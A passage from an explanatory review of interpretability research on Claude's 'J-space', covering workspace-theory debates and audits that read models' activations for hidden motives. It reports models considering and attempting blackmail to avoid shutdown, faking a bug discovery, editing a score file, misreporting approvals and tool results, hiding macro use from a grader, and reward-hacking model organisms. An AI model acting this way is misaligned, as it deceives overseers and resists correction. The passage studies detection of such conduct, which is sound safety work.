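A model can also bring a concept into the J-space on request. Sonnet 4.5 was asked to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" over successive layers. A task can also bring a concept into the J-space without naming it. In one passage where the next word had to be an adjective, the model supplied one, but "adjective" never appeared in the readout. When the model was asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage.

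The model's control is imperfect. Telling it to ignore a concept made the concept less common in the readout than telling it to think about the concept, but more common than not mentioning it. People have similar trouble when told not to think of a white bear.

### Evidence for broadcasting

If many parts of the network use J-space contents, the network's weights should respond to J-lens directions more than to others. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by passing single directions through the next layer's feed-forward network, F, and measuring the length of the output:

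gain(v) = ‖F(v)‖ / median of ‖F(u)‖ over random directions u

The gain for J-lens vectors was about 1 in the early layers, rose to about 10 in the middle layers, and fell near the output. The gain stayed near 1 throughout for the directions that individual neurons in the previous layer write to.

A high gain shows that the network responds strongly, but the response may come from only a few of its parts. The massive activations in section 3 come from a feed-forward network that responds very strongly to one direction and produces nearly the same output every time. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also examined connections to individual neurons, and found that J-space directions connect to more neurons and have stronger connections. They describe the gain as a first approximation because the network never receives one direction alone in real text.

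Each attention head multiplies what it reads by a fixed matrix and writes the result at another token position. The researchers gave this matrix two scores. The first measured how much the matrix enlarges J-lens vectors. The second measured whether each J-lens vector, after multiplication, is still more similar to its original than to other J-lens vectors, so a head that turned "lightning" into "rugby" would score low. They compared the second score with the same score for random directions so that a head that copies everything would get no credit.

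Removing the 1% of middle-layer heads that did best on both scores cut reports of injected concepts from 54% to 9% (section 6). The researchers repeated the selection for other sets of directions, including neuron outputs and a randomly rotated copy of the J-lens vectors, and found no heads that relayed any of these sets as well as the best heads relayed the J-lens vectors.

Removing the J-lens heads also changed the J-space in ordinary text. At the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 tokens in the readout stayed there, compared with 86% when the researchers removed random heads. The model's next-word prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. These heads therefore seem to affect the contents of the model's J-space more than its next-word predictions.

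The behavioural evidence for broadcasting is weaker, because at normal strength the same swap failed more often than it worked when applied to several different questions (section 6).

"Broadcast" may also mean less in a language model than in the original theory. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, point out that in the theory a broadcast reaches every specialised module. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models are divided into such modules. A model may instead consist of many overlapping circuits of varying sophistication, in which case "broadcast" can only mean that a representation influences many of them. Butlin and colleagues also note that the scores for attention heads are averages, so each head might relay only a fragment of the J-space, or relay it inaccurately.

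### Evidence for ignition

In the brain, entry into the workspace seems to be all or nothing. When a person consciously notices a stimulus, activity suddenly grows and spreads through much of the brain about a quarter of a second after the stimulus appears. A slightly weaker stimulus causes only a brief local response. At the threshold, the same stimulus sometimes produces one result and sometimes the other, with little in between. Dehaene and Naccache call the sudden spread of activity ignition.

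Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar with blends of two country names, using 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. From about layer 38, the activations switched abruptly from one country to the other (section 5). At around the same depth, one of the two countries began to appear in the J-lens readout even for the most ambiguous blends. Which country such a blend resolved to depended on the sentence, and few sentences left it in between.

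The researchers ran this analysis after Dehaene and Naccache wrote in a draft of their commentary that the paper did not establish ignition. They welcome the result but still say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". Dehaene and Naccache had originally proposed showing a model an image at gradually increasing contrast. The J-space representation should switch on at a threshold, while activity in earlier layers rises steadily. This would test whether a faint input enters the J-space at all, whereas the blends test which of two strong inputs dominates.

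The blending result also has a simpler explanation. The model never saw half-French, half-Chinese names in training, so later layers may treat a blend as a slightly corrupted version of the nearest real name. Gurnee and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Janiak and colleagues that middle-layer activations in general tend to stay stable as the input changes and then switch sharply.

The switch also isn't confined to the J-space. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in activations, so if the whole activation jumps from one country to the other, most of the jump must lie outside it. The J-space part became sharp slightly earlier. This would be consistent with the J-space settling first and the rest following, and workspace theory predicts that ignition spreads to the circuits that first processed the stimulus. But the timing alone can't show which part drives the other.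 Researchers could test this by holding the J-space part at its blended value and checking whether the rest still switches.

### Recurrence, dedicated units and capacity

Dehaene and Naccache consider the lack of recurrence a key difference between Claude and the brain. Loops between brain regions can sustain a thought for as long as a person attends to it, and they remain active when the person is doing nothing. In a transformer, information passes through the layers once, in one direction, and nothing happens without input.

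Two features of language models make up for some of this. Successive layers can act as successive steps in time, as when 21 becomes 42 and then 49 in the sum in section 6. Gurnee and colleagues note that a network without loops can reproduce anything a looped network does for as many steps as it has layers. A model can also continue a computation past its last layer by writing tokens and reading them back, but each token carries far less information than an activation.

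The brain may also have cells that specialise in broadcasting, while the J-space uses the same neurons as everything else in the model. Dehaene and Naccache regard this difference as an implementation detail that matters little to whether a machine could have a workspace.

Capacity is harder to compare. People can hold about three or four items in working memory, whereas about 25 J-lens vectors are active at once. Dehaene and Naccache think 25 is too high, because several vectors may describe one thing, and they prefer the estimate of one or two unrelated items per layer, which comes from the word lists. Butlin and colleagues worry instead that the true workspace, if there is one, might hold more than the J-lens shows, because the lens can't detect concepts without a one-token name.

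Butlin and colleagues also ask whether the J-space is a single structure. They think the evidence strongly supports the claim that a model has a set of representations it can report and reason with. But these could be a mixed collection, with some useful for arithmetic and others for creative writing, for example, and a separate mechanism for each. A workspace would need shared mechanisms that control what enters, so that the current contents affect what can enter next.

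Arithmetic and other contents seem to interfere with each other. When the model had to think about a sum and a kind of object together, the two rarely shared a token (section 5). However, this might be because the model attends to one task at a time. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

### A working memory for intermediate results

Nanda argues that anyone who knew how transformers work could have expected something like the J-space. His account doesn't depend on any comparison with the brain.

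Models can solve problems that take several steps without writing out the steps. A model that computes (3 + 4) × 2 in the natural way works out 7 and then doubles it, so it has to store the 7 somewhere. Layers pass information to each other only through the residual stream, so the 7 has to be there, probably as a direction.

Nanda uses the name "Michael Jordan" to illustrate why many circuits would use the same direction. When a model reads the name, early layers look up many facts about Jordan, including basketball and Chicago, before the model has computed which of them it will need. Later circuits might use "basketball" to answer a question, predict the name of a stadium or interpret a joke. Other players' names should also produce "basketball". Suppose five circuits can produce this concept and eight can use it. If each pair had its own format, the model would have to learn up to 40 connections,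 but with one shared direction it needs only 13.

This doesn't yet explain why the shared direction should be related to the output word. One reason is that a model may use the concept to output the word "basketball", among other things. Nanda also suggests that training could align the shared direction with the output word. Any direction would work as long as all the circuits used it, and each training example adjusts only a few circuits, in a somewhat arbitrary way. Suppose four adjustments are (1, 3), (1, −3), (1, 2) and (1, −2), where the first coordinate points towards the output word. They add up to (4, 0), because the arbitrary parts cancel while the small part they share accumulates.

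This account also explains some of the J-lens's strengths and weaknesses. Nanda attributes most of its advantage over the logit lens to counting later tokens. For example, "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan" but may well come up later. He expects the J-lens to miss concepts with no single token, such as 22 in a model that splits numbers into digits. A concept that only one circuit produces and only one other uses doesn't need the shared direction, which would explain why the model can break lines at the right width without any numbers in the readout.

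"Working memory" is an imperfect analogy for the J-space. Human working memory fades within seconds, but a transformer can use attention to retrieve what it computed at any earlier token, so the J-space doesn't have to carry information from one token to the next. Gurnee and colleagues point out that its contents may therefore change more abruptly than human thoughts do.

Nanda finds the evidence for a working memory overwhelming, mainly because of the reasoning swaps. He has no strong opinion on whether the J-space resembles a global workspace. He says the comparison seemed to produce useful predictions, but that it is easy to read too much into such successes afterwards.

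The global workspace and working-memory accounts both predict most of the experimental results, including shared directions, intermediate steps that researchers can swap, and routine tasks that bypass the J-space. Global workspace theory also predicts ignition and competition for limited space, but the evidence for these is less clear. The working-memory account therefore explains the best-established results with fewer assumptions. It is less able to explain how the model summons a concept when told to. Nanda was surprised by that result and has no good explanation for it, whereas global workspace theory predicts this kind of control.

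### Is the result built into the method?

In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that much of the evidence follows from how the researchers defined the J-lens. He says the lens measures "smeared reportability", an activation's influence on what the model says, averaged over many texts. In his view, reportable information will naturally be available for reasoning too. He thinks "broadcast" may mean only that later layers are more likely to use such information, and "ignition" only that the model settles on an interpretation of an ambiguous input.

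He is right about the simplest experiments, in which the model names the concept that the researchers swapped in. The reasoning swaps are different, because the definition of the "spider" vector doesn't guarantee that swapping it will change an answer about legs. A model could have used one set of directions to talk about spiders and another to work out how many legs they have.

The controls in section 6 also count against a purely definitional explanation. When Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the J-lens, the small part of each vector in the J-space still had the largest effect on the model's answers. And if J-lens vectors simply had a strong effect on all output, swapping Spanish for French should have changed the language the model wrote in, but it didn't.

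The objection is stronger against the evidence for broadcasting. Butlin and colleagues point out that we should expect the J-lens to find vectors with large effects inside the model. A direction can have a large effect on the final layer if the layers in between amplify it, so choosing directions by that effect will favour those that are strongly amplified. Random directions and the outputs of single neurons were not chosen this way, which makes them weak controls. The rotated J-lens vectors are also weak controls, because rotation preserves the angles between them but points the whole set towards a part of the space where the model may respond less.

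SAE features are a better comparison because an SAE learns them by reconstructing activations, not from their effects on the output. Gurnee and colleagues ranked the features by how strongly their J-lens scores concentrate on a few tokens. Doubling all of a feature's scores wouldn't change its rank, so the ranking doesn't directly favour features with large effects. The top 1% still had the highest gain, which in some layers exceeded that of the J-lens vectors. A stricter test would compare directions with equally large effects on the final layer, some affecting a few words and others many. If their gains were the same, the amplification would not depend on how many words a direction affects.

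Nanda's argument about training suggests another deflationary explanation. Gradient training adjusts every layer according to its effect on the output words, and the J-lens is itself an average of gradients, so readable words might appear in any network trained this way, whether or not it had a working memory. But the same training also produced the character count for line breaks, which the readout barely shows, and most SAE features don't correspond to a small set of words either. Gradient training may help explain why some directions line up with words, but it doesn't explain why those directions carry the intermediate steps of reasoning, or why so many other useful directions don't line up with words.

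A self-described AI researcher, commenting on The Intrinsic Perspective, accepts that models reuse directions for intermediate values but argues that any network that chains steps efficiently would do so. The commenter concludes that the workspace comparison "adds no predictive content" and that only sharp ignition could show that it was needed. Nanda holds a similar view but considers the discovery of such directions important in its own right.

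Hoel's most specific criticism concerns the division into early, middle and late layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how similar each pair of J-lens vectors is within a layer, then compared these patterns of similarity between layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the layers fell into three blocks. Hoel considers this an important result because the researchers calculate the lens separately for each layer, and nothing in the method forces neighbouring layers to match. But he cites someone else's analysis of open models, apparently run with Anthropic's code, that found no sharp division into three blocks. Nanda's group also found a less clean pattern in Qwen. Gurnee and colleagues themselves report that the transitions are more gradual in some models, and that measuring only some of the layers made them look sharper than they are.

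Hoel also objects that the researchers left the last layers out of the workspace because the readout there mostly matches the next word. If reportability defines the workspace, those layers should qualify more than any others. Gurnee and colleagues concede that they chose this boundary partly after seeing the results and have no principled definition for it. Some independent evidence supports a difference between early and late J-space layers, since removing a concept's direction has different effects in each (section 6). But this difference doesn't require a sharp boundary. A model could gradually turn intermediate results into output while still using them for reasoning, so the missing blocks are a much bigger problem for the claim of a distinct workspace than for the claim of a working memory.

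### Access and experience

The philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of "conscious" in 1995. Information is access conscious if a system can use it freely to reason and to control what it does and says. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with pain. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an introduction to the research, concludes that the J-space resembles access consciousness but that simply calling it conscious would go too far. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience. Their paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times, according to Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026).

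How much the J-space has to do with experience depends on how the two kinds of consciousness are related. Dehaene and Naccache think that being conscious of something is just having it enter the workspace, but they urge caution about comparing Claude with people because Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events. Butlin and colleagues call the paper the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models to come from studying their internals, but remain very uncertain whether these models experience anything. Global workspace theory was designed to explain why some human mental states are conscious and others are not, so it could easily leave out a condition that every human meets, such as having a living body.

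Hoel's objection is strongest here. If a theory identifies consciousness with information being available for report, and researchers also use reports to decide what is conscious, the theory can never be proved wrong. Finding reportable information in Claude would then meet the theory's criterion without providing independent evidence of experience.

Ablating the J-space made Claude's descriptions of its stream of consciousness mechanical and detached (section 6), which might seem to provide such evidence. Without ablation, "thinking" was among the top ten words in the readout at 58% of token-layer combinations, "feeling" at 17% and "conscious" at 7%. These words were less common among the model's predictions for the next word, so the readout wasn't just repeating what the model was about to write. Removing only the attention heads that relay J-space contents caused about a third of the drop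 in experiential language. The effect was smaller when the researchers asked direct questions such as "What's it like to be you, right now?"

But the ablation did the same to descriptions of other people. Asked to imagine someone waiting by the phone for news they dread, the altered model gave a detailed account that read more like a log of events. Its stories also used less experiential language, although their quality fell only slightly. Nobody would take the model's normal account of this person as a report of its own experience, and a model could have learned to write such accounts entirely from human writing. The result isn't evidence against experience either, because a model that had experiences might keep them after losing the ability to describe them.

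## Using the J-space to look for hidden motives

Developers can also use the J-lens to look for a model's hidden motives, which doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness. Before releasing a model, they test it in situations where it could lie, cheat or do harm, but its output doesn't always show why it acted as it did. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to transcripts from these tests, called alignment audits, and to two models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The readouts often contained words like "fake" or "leverage" that the models had not written.

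These words can appear in a readout for reasons other than the model's motives. "Blackmail" might appear because the model intends it, because the model is considering it or has rejected it, or because the text describes an opportunity for it. A passing mention can be enough to put a word in the readout (section 6).

### The blackmail test

In this test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives readouts from several points in the prompt, before the model has written anything.

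| What the model was reading | Words in the readout |
|---|---|
| Emails about the affair | leverage, black[mail], compromise, scandal |
| End of the incriminating email | evidence, confirmed, leaked |
| Announcement of the shutdown | threat, survival, shutdown, self, preservation |
| A timestamp showing that the shutdown was near | destruction, death, shutdown |
| Last position before the reply | leverage, threatening, assassination, murder, solution |

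Gurnee and colleagues think the model noticed an opportunity for blackmail, interpreted the shutdown as a threat to its existence, and then considered coercion. They made this interpretation after the fact, and a person reading the same emails might think of most of these words without wanting to blackmail anyone. Some of the words are probably just associations, since murder is not a realistic option for an email assistant. The readout is also a poor predictor of the model's behavior. In 180 unmodified runs, 30 on each of six versions of the scenario, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail.

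"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt, which suggests that the model recognised the scenario as artificial. To test whether this affected its behaviour, the researchers ablated the J-lens directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fictional", "simulation" and "mock", in layers 38–92 at every token position. They then generated another 180 replies.

| | Unmodified | Ablated |
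|---|---|---|
| Model states in its reasoning that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The unmodified model typically began its replies by calling the situation "clearly a test of my ethics". After ablation, it treated the shutdown as real, and in 13 replies it tried to blackmail the executive. In most of the others, it still refused because blackmail is wrong. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that evaluation awareness was only one cause of the model's good behaviour, and that removing it exposed a hidden tendency.

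Earlier studies had found that evaluation awareness makes misbehaviour less likely, so this result was closer to a prediction than the readout was. But the researchers had picked the 28 tokens from readouts on the same six prompts, so the result doesn't show that the same tokens would work on a new scenario.

### Did the ablation remove a belief or only some words?

In the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda offers a less interesting explanation. Ablating the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and each word it writes influences the rest of the reply. Once a model has written that it is being tested, it will probably refuse. The ablation might therefore have worked by keeping such words out of the reply, even if the model still represented the scenario as a test in some other way.

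Nanda still expects there to be some real effect, because the unmodified model didn't attempt blackmail even when it never mentioned a test. There were about 52 such replies (29% of 180). If the model had attempted blackmail in 7% of them, which is the rate after ablation, the probability of seeing no attempts would be

(1 − 13/180)⁵² ≈ 0.02

So leaving the words out doesn't seem enough to produce the increase. The calculation isn't conclusive, because it treats the replies as independent although they came from only six prompts. The replies that didn't mention a test may also be unusual, for example because the model had found another reason to refuse.

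A further experiment could prevent the model from writing the 28 tokens while leaving its activations unchanged. If blackmail became as common as it did under ablation, Nanda's explanation would be enough to account for the ablation result. Another experiment could ablate the directions only while the model reads the prompt, so that it could still write those tokens in its reply. Ablating unrelated but equally active directions would help control for general damage to the model.

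Even a clean result would leave a problem from section 4 unsolved. A model that can't represent "fictional" or "experiment" is in a state it may never reach by itself. Its behaviour in that state may differ from what it would do in a real company whose emails gave it no reason for suspicion.

An experiment with a sparse autoencoder has the same ambiguity. One of its features was most active on technical passages about topics such as neutron capture and the Hubble constant, so a researcher might have labelled it "technical writing". Its J-lens readout was "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the feature also responded to hoax papers and the blackmail prompt. Suppressing it cut the number of replies that called the scenario a test from 28 of 50 to 10 of 50. The lens evidently gave the better label, but suppressing the feature could also have made the model less likely to write the words in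 the readout.

### Readouts from other audits

In another test, Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research, and the auditor returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up research progress. As the model read the search results, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection", "prompt" and "fraud". A prompt injection is text planted in a model's input to manipulate it, so the model seems to have classified the results as an attack.

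Nanda was very impressed by this case because he would not have thought of that explanation himself. It plausibly explains why the model ignored the results, but not why it invented others. Gurnee and colleagues did not report changing these directions to see whether the model would mention the results.

The remaining cases come from audits of Opus 4.6:

- The model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared at the comma where it changed course, and "fake" appeared at the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception.
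- Instead of improving a system's performance, the model edited the file that held its score. The readout contained "manipulation" and "realistic".
- A helper agent approved the model's action, and the model presented this as a person's approval. The readout contained "fake" and "fraud".
- A tool returned a wrong value, and the model replaced it with the right one without saying so. "Hiding" appeared when the model called the tool, before there was any error to hide.

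The researchers attribute "hiding" in the last case to the instructions, which described tool calls as private, and not to a plan to conceal the error. In the other three cases, the words fit what the model did, but the researchers already knew what it had done when they interpreted the words, so "careful" or "deadline" might have seemed just as revealing.

### Models with a planted motive

A model organism allows a fairer test because researchers know what is wrong with it and can compare it with a model that lacks the flaw. The first one in the study was a reward hacker, a model that learned to get high scores on coding tasks by cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues had first trained it on artificial documents describing ways to cheat, then on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. During the coding tasks, it also began to misbehave in other ways (section 10 discusses why). Finally, they gave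 it safety training that rewarded good behaviour.

Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding requests, including one for a function to check credit card numbers, to a baseline model and three versions of the reward hacker, one from each stage. They made each reply start with "I", read the lens at that token, and counted words from a fixed list that included "fake", "trick" and "secretly". They found almost none for the baseline but many for all three versions of the reward hacker, even when the request gave them nothing to cheat on. The words did not appear on requests unrelated to coding.

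The comparison shows that the training changed the readout, but not that the words represent an intention. The words were already common after the first stage, before any training had rewarded the model for cheating. The documents from that stage were about cheating, so the words might reflect what the model had recently read. They became more common after the second stage, when the model had learned to cheat, and less common after the third. This pattern fits a motive better, although more exposure to cheating could have had the same effect. Nanda is not particularly impressed because he suspects this kind of broad misalignment is easy to detect anyway.

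The other model organism, built by Marks and colleagues, tries to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. It learned that reward models have biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and that it should exploit them without telling the user. At the start of its replies, "reward" or "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens on all kinds of prompts, including "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared in the baseline model, and the logit lens found neither in the misaligned one.

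In both experiments, the researchers already knew the flaw when they counted words that described it. An auditor without that knowledge would have seen "reward" in a list with "ai", "chat" and "assistant", and might have ignored it. Nanda still considers the result strong evidence that the lens can help generate hypotheses, since many researchers had taken a long time to find this model's objective. But he warns that narrow training may keep a model's activations focused on the training topic, which would make planted motives easier to find than real ones.

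### Describing activations in sentences

Two months before the J-lens paper, Anthropic had published another method for finding what a model leaves unsaid. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two modified copies of a model together. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a few paragraphs of text. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and has to produce an activation ĥ that is close to the original. The verbalizer's reward is

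−‖h − ĥ‖²

so it learns to write whatever helps the reconstructor. Nobody has a correct description of an activation to train on. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Some early runs without this step produced garbled text, even though their reconstructions kept improving. The finished autoencoders accounted for 60–80% of the variance in activations.

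Descriptions of activations in sentences can express more than a list of tokens. In one blackmail test, Opus 4.6 refused without mentioning a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". These descriptions can be false, and they often include invented quotations. Claims about a passage's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable. Researchers can't check claims about the model's reasoning against the text, as they can with claims about the passage.

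The method has produced hypotheses that other evidence then confirmed. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a native Russian speaker, even before the message gave any obvious hint of this. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples.

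The researchers also used edited descriptions to test a possible motive. When instructions to Opus 4.6 implied that even numbers would earn a reward, it answered a request for a random odd number with 42 and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took descriptions saying that even numbers were rewarded, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model at a single token of the instructions, along the difference between the two reconstructed activations. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did. It is better evidence of a motive than any of the readouts above, because the edit didn't mention odd numbers and the researchers could predict how the answer should change.

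In what appears to be the same tool scenario as the "hiding" case, the tool returned 492 and the model reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate analysis supported this by showing that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied mostly on its own result.

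The autoencoders also helped in a more realistic test, in which an AI auditor had to discover why a version of the model behaved oddly. Researchers had planted a motive in it to please reward models. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), when the auditor had no access to the training data, it succeeded 12–15% of the time with the autoencoders' descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools, so it still failed in most attempts.

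### When two methods agree

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the autoencoder on evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. Their J-lens score was the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the readout, minus the average for 100 unrelated words such as "guitar". They applied it to audit transcripts in which the autoencoder had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unstated awareness. A flagged position had a higher J-lens score than an unflagged one 85% of the time.

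The score also behaved as expected in tests where the researchers could predict the result. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. It also fell when they made test prompts more realistic, for example by rewriting an exam question as a message from a chemist. This drop appeared in all eleven sets of prompts, though it was statistically significant in only eight. The autoencoder had given similar results in the same tests.

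Two methods that agree are more convincing than one, but how much more depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose 10% of transcripts contain real suspicion of a test, and each method detects 80% of these cases but also raises a false alarm on 10% of the others. If one method raises an alarm, the probability of real suspicion is

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09) ≈ 47%

If both do and their errors are independent, it rises to

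0.064 / (0.064 + 0.009) ≈ 88%

But if both methods always raise the same false alarms and detect the same real cases, the second alarm leaves the probability at 47%.

The two methods probably share mistakes, because both rely on the model's own links between activations and words. The J-lens gets its words from the model's unembedding matrix and from how activations affect its output, while the verbalizer and reconstructor both start as copies of the model. If an activation is associated with "evaluation" because the conversation is about evaluations, both methods may report the word even though the model isn't representing itself as being tested. Nanda makes a similar point and concludes that the agreement between the methods only somewhat supports each one. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the same concern about audits in which most evaluators come from one model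 family.

In another comparison, an AI auditor used either the J-lens or the autoencoder to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented in six transcripts. It did about as well with the J-lens as with the autoencoder on four transcripts, and worse with the J-lens on the other two. However, the correct answers came from the autoencoder study, so the test mainly measured how well the J-lens reproduced that study's findings.

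The disagreements are in some ways more informative. In the Russian case, the J-lens showed no words related to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, while the autoencoder did. When researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, which suggests that the autoencoder was right and the J-lens missed something. (The auditor saw only one layer of the J-lens readout, so other layers might have shown it.)

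### False alarms

Nobody has measured how often the J-lens wrongly suggests a motive. That would require many transcripts in which researchers know the motive is absent, and they don't know this for most real behaviour.

The comparison with the autoencoder shows why even a fairly good score could mislead an auditor. A threshold that catches 75% of the positions the autoencoder flagged and 20% of the others would be roughly in line with the 85% result. Applied to all 94,000 positions, it would pick out about 150 flagged positions and nearly 19,000 others. Some of the others might be real cases that the autoencoder missed, but an auditor would have to read thousands of them to find out.

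High scores also occur outside tests. Six of the 16 sets of test transcripts scored no higher on average than ordinary conversations with Claude. The autoencoder flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, but in both the user was designing an evaluation, so the topic alone could explain the flags.

Even a correct flag for evaluation awareness can mean different things. Anthropic reports that descriptions showed evaluation awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of tests of whether a model would take destructive actions while coding. On the SWE-bench problems, the descriptions sometimes named the benchmark, but a model can recognise a well-known set of problems without suspecting that anyone is testing its honesty.

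Nanda therefore recommends the J-lens for generating hypotheses early in an investigation, but is less confident about using it to confirm them. He expects many false positives, and says that finding evaluation awareness in a readout would moderately raise his estimate that the model was aware of the test. Confirming a hypothesis requires evidence that could have contradicted it, such as the faulty training examples in the Russian case or the change to odd numbers after the edit.

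### Use in recent audits

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of automated shortcut. It used one anyway, then added a line to its code saying it had used none. The autoencoders' descriptions of its activations suggested that it added the line to mislead the grader.

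It is harder to tell what the J-lens has contributed since its publication in July 2026. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reviews the system card for those models, the safety report Anthropic publishes with a release. The review lists unstated evaluation awareness and knowing fabrication among the findings of "white-box analysis" (examining a model's internals). The list doesn't include the method behind each finding, so these findings aren't evidence for or against the J-lens.

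Such methods become more important as models recognise tests more often. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier models to state that it is being evaluated. Nanda expects larger models to be able to do more reasoning without writing it down, which would make their written reasoning a less complete record.

### Motives that leave no trace

An empty readout is not evidence that a model has no hidden motives. The autoencoder gives reason for caution, because on the blackmail test it detected evaluation awareness less often than Opus 4.6 stated it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled only 50 tokens from each long reply, but even tokens right next to an explicit statement of evaluation awareness produced descriptions that didn't mention it.

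Routine processing can bypass the J-space (section 6), and Gurnee and colleagues say that sufficiently practised misconduct might do the same. Most of their examples involve a model in an unusual situation, such as facing a shutdown or failing to find a bug, where it probably had to work out what to do. They have not shown that the J-lens would detect misconduct that training had made habitual.

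## How training creates subspaces that nobody designed

MacDiarmid and colleagues trained the reward hacker in section 9 to cheat on coding tasks, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on one narrow task, writing insecure code. After training on 6,000 examples, the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. The model had therefore learned more than how to write insecure code, but the training data don't show what else it learned.

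### Extracting a direction

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o by training it on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to look for what had changed inside the model.

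They trained the SAE on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from its pretraining, and then searched its 2.1 million latents as follows.

1. Measure how much each latent's average activity on 44 test questions rises after fine-tuning, and keep 1,000 candidates.
2. Steer the original GPT-4o with each candidate, and keep the ten that produce the most misaligned answers while at most 10% of answers are incoherent.
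3. Steer the misaligned models the opposite way, and check that they improve.
4. Label the ten latents from the texts that activate them most.

The latent with the strongest effect was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. It was also active on jailbreaks that try to get around a model's safety training by asking the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Steering with it made the original model misaligned, and steering against it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Most of the other nine latents were related to sarcasm or fiction.

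A difference of averages is a simpler method that doesn't need an SAE. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, took a misaligned and an aligned answer to each of 50 questions and averaged the activations over each answer's tokens. The direction at a given layer is then

v = average over questions of (h_misaligned − h_aligned)

The two answers to a question also use different words, so v may partly represent content or style, as Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge.

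### Transfer between models

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim by Soligo and colleagues (2025) that misaligned models converge on the same direction. Soligo and colleagues had found cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between models fine-tuned on different datasets. Li and colleagues tried a wider range of data. Some of it expressed harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, because training on such data can also cause emergent misalignment. They also rewrote some datasets as code without changing the content.

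| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | bad medical advice, risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | bad medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | bad medical advice, unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | bad medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | bad medical advice, unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

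The directions were similar when both datasets consisted of advice or chat, and much less similar when one of them was code. The Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. Those two directions are nearly perpendicular, so removing one should leave the other almost intact. The insecure-code direction may therefore have a different role in the medical model, perhaps keeping its answers aligned. Ablating a random direction would show whether the increase is specific to this one.

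Models with similar directions may also share the components that produce them. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of Qwen 2.5 3B on different kinds of bad advice. They ranked attention heads by how far each head's output moved the original model's activation towards v. The same three heads were in the top five for all three copies. They replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the outputs of the same heads in the original model.

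| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
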